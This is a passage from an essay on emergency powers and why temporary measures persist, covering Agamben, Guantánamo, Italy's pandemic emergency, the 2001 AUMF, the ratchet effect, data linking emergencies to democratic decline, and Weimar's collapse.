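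Brännström answers by listing what the government, Congress and the Supreme Court did. The government based the order on a resolution of Congress. The Defense Department wrote rules for the commissions in 2003 and 2004, and added a yearly review of each detention. In June 2004 the Supreme Court held in *Rasul v. Bush* that detainees could challenge their detention in federal court. Nine days later the department set up another tribunal to decide who was an "enemy combatant". Congress restricted detainees' access to the courts in 2005. The Supreme Court struck down the commissions in 2006, and within months Congress re-established them by statute and restricted access to the courts again. In June 2008, after Brännström's article appeared, the Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* that detainees had a constitutional right to challenge their detention.

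Agamben could not have discussed much of this because it happened after he wrote, but officials were arguing over legal precedents and categories from the start. In *Guantánamo Bay and the Annihilation of the Exception*, the legal scholar Fleur Johns (2005) had already described the camp as a place where legal procedure operated "in excess", disputing the common view that law had broken down or withdrawn there.

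Agamben could reply that none of these rules protected the detainees, which was largely true for years, and the prison was still open two decades later. But lawyers could still challenge the rules, as they did in 2004, 2006 and 2008. Agamben rejects this course because he thinks there is no way back from the permanent exception to the rule of law, and that the task is to move beyond law altogether. Brännström considers this fatalistic, since legal argument seemed to be one of the best means the detainees had. Guantánamo also suggests that a growing number of statutes, review boards and definitions is often a sign that a mandate is expanding.

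### One name for very different governments

Prozorov's main criticism is that Agamben uses "state of exception" in two senses: a sudden break with the norm, as in Schmitt, and a condition so common that nobody can tell it from the norm. Moving between them lets Agamben present each new emergency as both unprecedented and typical. The philosopher Jacques Derrida teased him for wanting to be "twice first", the first to announce something new and the first to recall that it had always been so.

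The two senses apply to different kinds of government. A liberal democracy normally has to declare an emergency before it can suspend rights, by a set procedure and for a limited time, whereas totalitarian rulers can ignore rights at any time. Prozorov asks why democracies declared emergencies in 2020 if the exception was already permanent. He would place cases on a scale from a parliament's limited response to a particular disaster to the indefinite suspension of basic rights.

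Without such a scale, Agamben's thesis, taken literally, gives a legislator no reason to prefer a sixty-day power with judicial review to an open-ended power without it. *Agamben, Hegel, and the State of Exception* makes the same point about what comes after an emergency. If all legal order is suspended, no criteria remain for deciding what should replace it, and the result may as easily be a totalitarian state as a liberal one.

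### The pandemic as a test

On 26 February 2020, as northern Italy closed schools and sealed off towns, Agamben called the measures "frenetic, irrational and entirely unfounded" in *The Invention of an Epidemic* (2020). He relied on a statement by Italy's National Research Council that most infections were mild, and compared the disease to ordinary flu. He wrote that, with terrorism exhausted as a reason for exceptional measures, an epidemic offered the ideal pretext. He was badly wrong about the disease. According to a defence published by Ill Will, he never firmly denied the virus and was questioning how governments managed it. That reading fits his later texts better than *The Invention of an Epidemic*, where he refers to an "alleged epidemic".

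By 17 March, in the last of the *Three Notes on the Virus (in sequence)*, Agamben had set aside the question of how serious the disease was. He now argued that Italians would give up work, friendship and even funerals to avoid falling ill, and that this showed they believed in nothing but bare life. He also made a testable prediction that governments would very likely try to continue their experiments after the emergency by closing universities, moving teaching online and ending political and cultural meetings. In May, *Requiem for the Students* (Agamben, 2020) treated the plan to hold the next year's lectures online as confirmation. He compared professors who agreed to teach online with those who had sworn loyalty to the Fascist regime in 1931, which shows how little his theory helps to distinguish serious cases from mild ones.

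Tim Christiaens, who was writing a doctoral thesis on Agamben, replied within weeks in *Must Society be Defended from Agamben?* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2020). He saw the emergency declarations as signs of institutional breakdown after years of cuts to health services, rather than a plot to dominate the population. But he thought Agamben had one strong argument, that emergency tools tend to stay in use after a crisis. His example was China's health-code app, which assigned citizens a colour based on their possible exposure and could easily be used for other purposes.

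Most of Italy's pandemic measures ended. According to Protezione Civile's *Coronavirus* (2022), the state of emergency lasted from 31 January 2020 to 31 March 2022. The Local reports that governments extended it many times. The system that graded regions by risk ended with it. ANSA (2022) reported that the panel of scientific advisers and the special commissioner's office ended then too. A health ministry unit took over the remaining work until the end of the year. Workers still needed a health pass for a few more weeks. Universities reopened their lecture halls, and people resumed meetings.

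Italy's state of emergency ended after twenty-six months, which counts against Agamben's prediction, though that is a long time for something temporary. In April 2020, Agamben asked in *A Question* (2020) by what legal means restrictions could outlast the emergency decrees. The means was another decree, which the cabinet issued in March 2022 to end the emergency while keeping some rules in force. Parliament then converted the decree into an ordinary law, as Smilari (2023) records in *Termination of the state of health emergency*. This is the routine that Agamben describes, in which ministers legislate and parliament ratifies afterwards. Under the Italian constitution, however, such a decree lapses unless parliament converts it within sixty days.

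### Permanence without a decision

Prozorov thinks Agamben kept Schmitt's picture of an all-powerful decision but was horrified by what Schmitt admired. The French part of *State of Exception* suggests a different picture. Nobody in Paris seems to have decided between 1914 and 1939 that ministers should routinely make law by decree. Poincaré asked for decree powers for four months. Laval wanted to save the franc, Blum wanted to devalue it, and Daladier faced both an economic crisis and Nazi Germany. Parliament could weigh each of these reasons, and it once refused a request.

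Someone who had learned from Schmitt to look for the person who decides would have watched for another Cromwell and seen a parliament voting. Agamben adds to Schmitt the idea that an exception can become permanent without anyone choosing to make it so. Safeguards against an ambitious officeholder do not address this danger. Requiring a fresh vote for every extension may not stop it either, since the French parliament gave its powers away by voting.

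## Why do temporary powers last and spread?

French deputies repeatedly voted for decree powers between the wars, each time for a new reason. Six mechanisms help explain why such votes are common. Voters blame officials for disasters but rarely for needless precautions. Agencies and their suppliers come to depend on a power. An existing power is easy to use again. Officials can stretch vague wording to cover new situations, secrecy hides failures, and people get used to the new rules.

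### Who takes the blame

If a minister ends a power and an attack follows, reporters will ask why, but no particular event would prompt them to write about the renewal of a power that nobody needs.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that keeping a power does 1 unit of harm a year, counting money, inconvenience and lost liberty. Without the power, there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that would do 500 units of harm, and the power eliminates that risk. It therefore prevents an expected 0.001 × 500, or 0.5 units of harm a year. This is less than the harm it does, so society should end the power.

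The official who decides faces different losses. She bears only a hundredth of society's loss from keeping the power, or 0.01 units a year. But if she ends the power and the disaster happens, she loses her career and reputation, which she values at 100 units. Her expected loss from ending it is 0.001 × 100, or 0.1 units. That is ten times her loss from renewing it, so she renews.

On these figures, society should end the power once the annual chance of disaster is below 0.2 per cent, but the official would wait until it was below 0.01 per cent, twenty times lower. If the disaster would cost 5,000 units, the power would avert an expected loss of 5 and society should keep it. The official would renew it in either case, so even twenty renewals in a row are weak evidence that a power is worth having.

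American national emergencies fit this pattern. Each one lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which is a kind of sunset clause. Yet 32 were in force in February 2020, as Kemp reports in *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), and presidents of both parties had kept renewing them. Some of those renewals were surely justified, but the annual deadline did little to separate them from the rest.

### Dependants and second uses

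A power that lasts for several years acquires staff, suppliers and beneficiaries. Each of them would lose a lot if it ended, while everyone else would gain only a little, so its active defenders usually outnumber its active opponents. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, from the Mercatus Center, the economic historian Robert Higgs calls such defenders opportunists and finds them inside and outside government. They need not be powerful. In *Government Growth*, Higgs traces New York City's rent controls to the Second World War, and the tenants who pay less because of these controls have an obvious reason to defend them.

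Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, calls one group of beneficiaries the "Stalker Complex". It consists of intelligence agencies, which gain control from emergency surveillance, and technology companies, which profit from personal data. He shows that both benefit, but not that their interests caused any particular government to act. An agency that asks to keep a power may also be right about the danger.

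Reuse depends more on cost than on interests. If a database costs 100 million to build and 1 million to adapt, it can easily be worth adapting for a purpose that could never have justified building it. Laws can be reused in the same way. In October 2008, during the banking crisis, the British government froze the assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank, under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, which parliament had passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody accused the bank of terrorism, but the Act also covered threats to the British economy, and ministers in a hurry used it because it was already available.

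### Sixty words

A mandate's wording can allow it to expand without amendment. The United States Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September 2001, three days after the 11 September attacks, and it became law four days later. Its central sentence, sixty words long, lets the president use force against the nations, organisations or persons that he determines "planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or that harboured those who did.

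Congress rejected a White House draft that would also have covered pre-empting future terrorism in general. According to FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, members meant the text to cover al-Qaeda and the Taliban, who had sheltered it in Afghanistan, but the sentence names neither group. It also has no end date or geographical limit. Carlissa Carson, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, told The Washington Times (2025) that the lack of these limits is part of the reason it has lasted.

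Successive administrations have read the sentence as covering "associated forces" of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, a phrase that does not appear in it. This has some logic, since a group that joins an enemy's war becomes an enemy too. Congress adopted the phrase in a defence act for 2012, which affirmed the power to detain people in such forces. From 2014 the government applied the authorisation to the Islamic State (ISIS), on the ground that ISIS had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. By then al-Qaeda had disowned ISIS and the two were fighting each other in Syria, so the government was using a law against the people behind one attack to fight their rival.

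FCNL counts at least 19 countries where administrations have used the 2001 authorisation to justify counterterrorism operations. It was still in force in September 2026, when Bomboy noted in *Looking Back* (2026) that presidents had cited it dozens of times. For 2025, the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) lists detention at Guantánamo Bay, operations against ISIS and al-Qaeda in Iraq and Syria, and strikes on two ISIS sites in Nigeria on Christmas Day. The report's entry on changes to the groups covered by the authorisation reads "No change" and does not list the groups. One passage bases the Nigerian strikes on the authorisation and another on the president's own constitutional authority, so an outsider cannot tell which limits applied.

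In December 2025 Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a repeal bill, the *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The official record lists no action after the bill was referred to a committee the same day. But that month Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorisations for the two wars against Iraq. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman, claimed some credit in *Rep. Roy Celebrates the Repeal of the 1991, 2002 Authorizations* (2025), so ending a power can occasionally help a politician.

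The Heritage Foundation's *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars* explains that those two authorizations could be repealed because their purposes were complete. Iraq had left Kuwait in 1991, and Saddam Hussein was dead. No president had relied mainly on either for years, and repeal would not affect operations against al-Qaeda or ISIS, so nobody could later blame a legislator for voting to end them. They also had the concrete end point that Schmitt demanded of a commissarial dictatorship. Even so, the first remained law for more than thirty years after Iraqi troops left Kuwait.

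Repealing the 2001 authorisation might change less than its critics hope, because a limit in one statute does not bind a government that can act under another power. The White House cites only the president's constitutional authority for the 2025 strikes on Iran, the Houthis in Yemen, and drug traffickers in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. Before striking the traffickers, the government designated them as terrorist organisations, another case of an existing tool being put to a new use.

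### Secrecy and habit

It is hard to tell whether a preventive power works, because the catastrophe may not happen even if the power is useless. Someone has to examine how officials used the power and what would have happened without it. In security matters, the records needed for this are usually secret, often for a good reason, since publishing them would help the next attacker. Intelligence agencies extended their surveillance after 2001, but the public learned how far only from leaks in 2013. Before then, most of the people who might have asked whether the programmes worked did not know they existed.

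Secrecy also leaves the overseer dependent on the agency for evidence. An official who knows that a programme has failed would have to tell the people who fund it. If nobody does, the next legislature renews the power because the previous one was confident in it.

People also get used to emergency powers, though this takes longer. Higgs and Twight, in *National Emergency and the Erosion of Private Property Rights*, say that Americans under emergency economic controls adjusted "first their actions, then their thinking". According to Higgs, many who had opposed a large federal government in 1930 wanted one after fifteen years of depression and war. In the Employment Act of 1946, the government committed itself to managing the economy in peacetime too. But people may also keep a policy because experience has persuaded them that it works, and an outside observer may be unable to tell this from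 habit.

The same doubt applies to England after the pandemic. Prospect's *Taking liberties* recounts that the lockdown law reversed the usual presumption that people may do whatever the law does not forbid, and that the health secretary reportedly called it "Napoleonic". In *When the Exception Makes the Rules*, a study of later policing laws, the criminologist Lambros Fatsis argues that exceptional powers became normal in the policing of public order. Those laws followed lockdown, but British governments had also restricted protest before 2020, so the timing alone cannot establish that lockdown made people more willing to accept such restrictions.

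### The ratchet effect

The best-known general claim about such powers is Higgs's argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government expands in a crisis and shrinks only partway afterwards, so it is larger at the start of each crisis than it was at the start of the last. He calls this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. The name slightly exaggerates his theory, because he accepts that governments reversed much of their wartime growth.

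His evidence includes long-run figures for government spending as a percentage of GDP. Four of the countries in *Government Growth* make a useful comparison:

| | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 32.4 |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
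| Japan | 8.3 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 35.9 |

Britain's share more than doubled between 1913 and 1920, while that of Sweden, which fought in neither world war, hardly moved. This is what Higgs would predict. But Sweden had almost caught up by 1960 and was far ahead by 1980. In a critique that Econlib (2014) quotes, the economist Tyler Cowen uses Sweden to argue that most of the growth would have happened anyway. War seems to have affected the timing of government growth more than its eventual size. Japan's share was lower in 1960 than in 1937, so even a major war does not always leave spending higher. The table omits the war years, so it cannot show the peak and partial retreat that define a ratchet.

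Higgs treats crises as one cause among several. He also cites industrialisation, the growth of cities, wider voting rights and the spread of socialist ideas, and says that crises and these trends affect each other. His main answer to statistical critics, in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, is that the most important legacies of crises are institutions and beliefs. For example, the Second World War produced a generation of well-connected officials who shaped American foreign policy for decades, an effect that would not show up in spending figures.

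This is a fair point about emergency powers, since a curfew can be harsh and cost the treasury very little. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, a weakness it shares with Agamben's account. Bjørnskov and Rode studied economic crises in 68 countries between 1975 and 2010 and found that crises led to more intervention under centrist and left-wing governments. They describe the results of earlier studies as mixed. Their finding suggests that the increase is a political choice rather than an automatic ratchet.

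### Posner and Vermeule's objections

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2003) reject the ratchet theory as an argument for stricter courts in emergencies. They object that it does not explain why executive power can rise in a crisis but cannot fall afterwards. They also find its picture of legislators implausible, because legislators who expected every emergency power to become permanent would weigh the permanent harm before agreeing to it. Posner and Vermeule think that technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do, and they accuse believers in the ratchet of ignoring opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights.

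The blame example shows how a power can last without anyone acting irrationally. The official renews it because she risks more blame by ending it. The legislators who grant a power in a frightened week are also usually not the ones who fail to end it ten years later. The danger was foreseeable in 2001, when Barbara Lee of California cast the only vote against the authorisation in either house and warned of an open-ended war. Posner and Vermeule could reply that the other members weighed this danger and thought the power worth having. With three days to decide, some probably did, and others probably did not dare to vote no.

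But blame explains why a particular power survives, not why the whole executive grows after every crisis. An explanation based on blame must also account for the many powers that ended. The United States dropped food rationing and general price controls within about two years of the Second World War, while rent control survived in New York. Rationing probably ended because it annoyed almost every voter every week, so politicians had more to lose by keeping it, whereas rent control had the support of the tenants it helped. On this view, powers are most likely to last when their burdens are spread thinly or fall on people with few votes.

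In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) also object that growth may be good. They were replying to the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet, who had suggested that officials use emergencies to enact what they already wanted. They agree that a crisis makes more policies politically possible, but doubt that politicians' motives are worse then than at other times. A crisis can also provide information. Before the attacks of September 2001 showed otherwise, airline security procedures assumed that hijackers would not be willing to die. Posner and Vermeule also credit American emergencies with social security, labour regulation, votes for women and the abolition of slavery.

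These examples show that a return to the old arrangements is not always desirable, but not that a power should continue by default. The relevant test is whether somebody with a real opportunity to refuse has approved the temporary power's extension. Emancipation began as a war measure, and the Thirteenth Amendment made it permanent after two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states had agreed. Women's suffrage went through the same procedure. Congress has never taken a comparable decision on whether the 2001 authorisation should cover ISIS, although it has funded the operations.

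### Panic at the top

Kemp thinks fear leads governments to extend their powers, and that the people who panic are often leaders rather than the public. In what he calls the "Stomp Reflex", governments tend to respond to a disaster by strengthening those at the top and restricting everybody else. Politicians expect the public to panic, he argues, but research on disasters finds that mass panic is rare and mutual help is common.

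He supports this with a review of Covid-19 responses that ranked police and army interventions, surveillance and activating an emergency response among the seven least effective of twenty measures. A government that chose measures only for their results would not have started with these. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, also think it plausible that governments use natural disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

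However, "reflex" is too strong a word. Kemp criticises Britain for locking down late and the United States for acting slowly, which is not what we would expect from governments that stamp down automatically. He also notes that Rome appointed dictators 95 times over three centuries and that they rarely abused the office. Posner and Vermeule add that fear can make people attend to a danger they had wrongly ignored, which would have been useful in early 2020. Kemp's argument works better as a warning about which measures frightened governments prefer than as a law about how they behave.

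### Threats and risks

Before an emergency power can expire or be renewed, someone has to persuade others that exceptional measures are justified. Securitisation theory, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others developed in the 1990s, treats "security" as a claim that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the nation, and that ordinary politics is too slow to protect it. If the audience accepts this claim, measures it would otherwise reject become acceptable. The theory concerns the effects of describing a danger this way, even when the danger is real. Wæver used it to question scholars who wanted to treat poverty and the environment as security issues.

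Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, apply the theory to proposals for protecting humanity as a whole and see two problems. First, someone has to speak for humanity, and powerful states may present their own interests as everybody's. Second, a mandate against risks covers far more people and activities than a mandate against threats, because a threat is close and has an identifiable cause, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that might make harm possible later. Hobson and Corry fear that security could become "all-pervasive".

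They treat Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example. This is somewhat unfair to him, since he declines to recommend the system he describes, and they offer no case in which existential language produced such powers. But the Pathogen Office shows why their distinction matters. If its task is to stop four people who have stolen a smallpox sample, the task ends when it catches them or destroys the sample. Making sure that nobody can ever build a dangerous virus is a task with no end, and it makes every biology student relevant to the office's work.

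## How often do emergencies harm the democracies that declare them?

Blame, vested interests and habit can keep an emergency power in force, but a legislator voting on one would also want to know how often that happens. Writers on the subject often fail to separate how many emergencies end from how much damage the others do. Suppose that 95 of every 100 emergencies last six months and the other five last thirty years. The 95 short emergencies would add up to 47.5 years of emergency rule and the five long ones to 150, so the long ones would account for about three-quarters of the total time.

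### How common emergencies are, and how long they last

In 2021, 166 of 180 constitutions had an emergency clause, and 123 let the government suspend constitutional rights, according to *Human Rights in Times of Emergency*, a report for the International Law Association by Binder, Cerna and colleagues (2025). In their chapter *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt count at least 137 countries that declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. Austria is the only country that has abolished its emergency clause and never brought one back.

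Most emergency declarations are lawful. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115, fewer than one in seven, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Surprisingly, violations were also more common where a second chamber had to approve the declaration, perhaps because a demanding procedure gives a government more rules to break.

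Houlihan and Underwood (2021), in *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic*, write that most constitutions set an automatic limit on an emergency's length, usually of two to six months. But *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that in 2017 only 36 per cent of constitutions both set a fixed period and required the legislature to approve any extension, up from 19 per cent in 1979.

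Some emergencies have lasted for decades. Binder and colleagues list those in Ireland (almost 56 years, ending in 1995), Syria (1963 to 2011) and Israel (in force since 1948). These cases are well known because they are extreme, while few scholars write about, for example, a flood emergency that ended on time. The well-known cases therefore don't show what the average emergency is like.

A fair estimate would need a list of all emergencies, including the uneventful ones. The State of Emergency Mapping Database (Zwitter, 2017) lists the causes and durations of more than 300 derogations between 1995 and 2015, in which states suspended some of their human rights obligations. *EmPower Data* (Stewart, 2024) covers declarations of emergency and martial law from 1995 to 2022. Even a complete list would have a weakness, because an emergency can end in law but continue in practice. In late 2014 Nigeria's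 legislature did not renew the emergency in three north-eastern states, but this made almost no difference to daily operations there, according to an American government report cited by Binder and colleagues.

### The emergencies of the pandemic

Covid-19 offers the closest thing to a full count of emergency declarations, because nearly every government faced the same danger at about the same time. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, found that 99 governments, half the world's total, had declared an emergency by 10 May 2020. They later counted at least 125 over the whole pandemic. ICNL's *What Happens to Civic Space After COVID?* counts 175 countries, but it includes emergency measures of any kind, which a government can take without declaring an emergency.

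The best figures on how emergencies ended come from International IDEA's *Taking Stock After Two Years of Covid-19* (2022). Of the 166 countries it covers, about 98 (59 per cent) declared some form of emergency. Many of these emergencies ended in mid-2020, and many governments declared new ones when infections rose again. By March 2022, 20 per cent of countries were still in their first emergency and another 44 per cent had declared at least one more. These shares add up to more than 59 per cent, so they must refer only to the countries that had declared an emergency. On that reading, about 20 countries had never ended their first emergency, 43 had ended it and later declared another, and 35 had ended their only emergency. By the winter of 2021–22, the number of emergencies no longer followed the number of cases.

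American states give a more complete picture, because all 50 declared an emergency and all were tracked. Half of the emergencies were still in force in late February 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022). Party control made a large difference. Emergencies remained in 12 of the 14 states where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, compared with 8 of the 23 where Republicans did. The virus alone can hardly explain that gap. Network for Public Health Law's *COVID State Emergency Declarations as of May 23 2023* (2023) shows that no state emergency remained by May 2023, including the second emergencies that five states had declared. In Wisconsin, ending the emergency took a decision by the state's supreme court.

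All 50 declarations ended, though some took almost three years. These states have working courts, regular elections and a constitution above their own, and the same record would be surprising in a weaker democracy. Emergency powers can also outlast the declaration, a form of normalisation that a count of expired declarations would miss. Binder and colleagues write that in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Romania the pandemic brought emergency powers into permanent institutions and gave the military a larger role in government, and that this continued after the crisis.

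Such a count would also miss governments that never declared an emergency. Hirakawa (2022) reports in *A Tale of Two Years* that declaring one was not associated with more violations of civil liberties during the pandemic. Countries that declared none made up only 41 per cent of all countries, but most of those where civil liberties declined significantly. Strong democracies could often pass ordinary laws instead, while authoritarian governments did not need special permission to restrict people.

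Turkey and Botswana show that a formal declaration of emergency can be a misleading sign of harm. Turkey relied on a 90-year-old public health law instead of declaring an emergency, and its government used the pandemic as an excuse to repress opponents and journalists. Botswana declared a full constitutional emergency, but its parliament debated it on live television, renewed it every six months and let it expire in September 2021. A researcher who recorded only declarations would classify Botswana as at risk and Turkey as safe. Bjørnskov and Voigt found more generally that governments with strong decree powers used them as a substitute for declaring an emergency. Argentina's president, for example, issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency.

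They also found that whether a government declared an emergency depended largely on political incentives, such as how easily it could declare one and what it would gain. Many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Calcea (2021) reports a broader count by the V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg that measures democracy, which found worrying violations of democratic standards in two-thirds of countries, including nearly half of all democracies. But these figures describe conduct in the pandemic's first year, and a government that violated democratic standards may still have given up its emergency powers afterwards.

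### Emergencies and democratic decline

The main study of lasting damage is Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), which used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to decline while an emergency was in force. Lührmann and Rooney identified declines using V-Dem's ratings, which draw on more than 3,000 experts, and identified emergencies using two other sources. They controlled for other influences, including economic development and inequality.

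*Autocratization by Decree*, a revised version, puts the figure at 75 per cent. Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the increase probably reflects changes in coding or analysis. The direction of the result is the same in both, but the exact number deserves little weight.

Democratic decline is 75 per cent more likely to begin under a state of emergency, but it is still unlikely in any given year. Lührmann and Rooney's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) reports 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown in V-Dem's data over about forty years. Spread over 60 countries, that is a little over two new declines a year for every hundred democracies. As a rough guide, if the annual risk without an emergency were 2 per cent, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 3.5 per cent.

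However, 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. Many declines without an emergency may also have ended in collapse, so we would need to compare the two groups to see how much the emergency contributed. Even so, a legislator may give more weight to a small chance of losing democracy altogether than to the many emergencies that end harmlessly.

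### Does the emergency cause the harm?

Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make the patient worse. It is hard to tell statistically whether emergencies damage democracy or are only a symptom of its decline, because leaders who want to seize power have the strongest reasons to declare them.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Of 1,000 democracies, 100 have a leader who wants to dismantle democracy. Whether or not the leader declares an emergency, 20% of these 100 democracies decline, as do 1% of the other 900. The would-be autocrats declare emergencies more often, in 40 of their 100 countries, compared with 200 of the other 900.

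| | Countries | Declines under would-be autocrats | Declines under other leaders | Share that decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 240 | 8 | 2 | 4.2% |
| No emergency | 760 | 12 | 7 | 2.5% |

In this example, democratic decline is two-thirds more common under an emergency, a figure between Lührmann and Rooney's two estimates, even though no emergency did any harm. Controlling for wealth and inequality would not solve the problem, because neither measures what a leader intends. Emergencies may still contribute to decline in real democracies, but a gap of this size could arise even if they had no effect.

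An insurgency or attempted coup can damage a democracy whether or not the government declares an emergency, and worse crises make a declaration more likely. Comparing countries with and without declarations can therefore overstate the harm done by emergency powers. But researchers also count governments that take sweeping powers by decree or under an old health law among the countries without an emergency. That raises the rate of decline in the comparison group and leads them to understate the harm.

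Leaders cannot cause natural disasters, so studying these emergencies partly separates the effects of emergency powers from the effects of the leaders who seek them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. He found no link between natural disasters and democratic decline, but he did find one for emergencies that governments declared because of man-made events at home. This is good evidence against the view that emergency powers corrupt whoever receives them. The study does not show whether the harm in the other cases came from the powers, the unrest or the leader. Peltz also found abuse less likely where a country had an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government.

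Bjørnskov and Voigt scored constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and on what it can then do, such as dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. In data on up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more of these powers, even after adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected. This contradicts the usual argument that such powers save lives. Human rights also suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier.

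This does not contradict Peltz, who studied only consolidated democracies, whereas Bjørnskov and Voigt included autocracies. Their result on deaths is also hard to interpret, because it was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. Powers nobody had activated can hardly have caused deaths directly. Perhaps governments in countries with generous constitutional emergency powers also tend to prepare badly or suppress bad news.

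In separate work on terrorism, they found that countries under a state of emergency had more repression and more attacks afterward. The repression is a harm whatever caused it. The extra attacks are weaker evidence that emergencies backfire, because a government that expects more attacks has a good reason to declare an emergency.

### Five democracies that declined

Unlike these statistics, case studies can follow a leader's decisions. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, each of which had at least 15 consecutive years of democracy before a substantial decline. Because the study includes only countries that had declined, it cannot be used to estimate how often emergencies lead to decline. An emergency that expired, as Botswana's did, would not have qualified a country for inclusion.

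The comparison can show how leaders use emergencies once they are already weakening a democracy. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study, some used formal emergency powers. From 2015, Hungary's government declared one emergency after another, over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and often gained powers that had nothing to do with the crisis. Others used equivalent powers under a different name. Venezuela's legislature passed an "enabling law" in 2000 that let President Hugo Chávez legislate alone, and he issued 49 decrees. In India, a long series of presidential orders amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Leaders also spoke as if ordinary procedure were too slow for the danger, as securitisation theory describes.

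The order of events helps show whether emergencies cause democratic decline. In Turkey, the government had tightened its control of the courts and the media before the failed coup of 2016. Two years of emergency rule then allowed mass purges, and voters approved a new presidential system while political activity was restricted. In South Korea, the only one of the five that V-Dem still classes as a democracy, the decline apparently began in 2013, eleven years before a president briefly imposed martial law. The emergency did not start the decline in either country, though it plainly sped it up in Turkey.

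Hungary fits this pattern less well. Early in the country's democratic decline, its government began repeatedly amending the constitution's emergency provisions, expanding its own authority and reducing oversight. A declaration of emergency would therefore have come too late to be a useful warning sign.

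## How did four emergencies outlast their causes?

Germany, the United States, France and El Salvador all had legal limits on emergency powers, but in each country some of the powers outlasted the crisis that had justified them. In Germany, the people who held the powers destroyed the constitution that limited those powers. American presidents renewed their emergencies every year until renewal became routine. France copied parts of its emergency regime into ordinary law before ending the emergency. El Salvador's legislature has extended its emergency every month since 2022, and most Salvadorans seem to approve.

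### Germany: a new regime

When public order was in serious danger, Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution let the president call in the army and suspend seven listed rights, including personal liberty, free speech and freedom of assembly. But the chancellor or a minister had to countersign each order, and the Reichstag could cancel it.

Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat and the republic's first president, used the article 136 times between 1919 and 1925. Some of his orders put down armed revolts, and others dealt with the economic crisis. In October 1923 he used it to depose Saxony's elected government, a coalition of Social Democrats and Communists, which set a precedent for Papen's takeover of Prussia nine years later. Yet the republic survived, and the Reichstag went back to making laws. Johnson argues in *Normalizing Emergencies* that constitutions collapse when permissive emergency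 laws meet a leader who ignores unwritten limits. Ebert's record supports this argument, since the article did far less damage under a president who wanted the republic to last.

Ebert's successor, the retired field marshal Paul von Hindenburg, also benefited from a flaw in the constitution. Article 48 allowed the Reichstag to cancel emergency decrees, but this was a weak check because another article allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag in response. In July 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning could not get his budget through the Reichstag, so Hindenburg issued it by emergency decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, and about a week later he issued an expanded version.

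In the election that September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees, partly because they feared another election. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to 44 and then to about 60. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germans had lived under government by decree for about two and a half years.

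On 27 February 1933 an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building. The next day Hindenburg signed the decree that suspended all seven rights "until further notice". Its stated purpose was defence against Communist violence, but the police soon used it against Social Democrats and trade unionists too. In Prussia alone they took about 25,000 people into "protective custody" in March and April. The decree also let the national government take over any state that failed to restore order. The Reichstag could have demanded the decree's withdrawal, but within a week of the decree the Nazis and their nationalist allies won a majority there.

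On 23 March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, even ones that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority. The police had arrested the Communist deputies and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall. The vote was 444 to 94, and only Social Democrats voted against.

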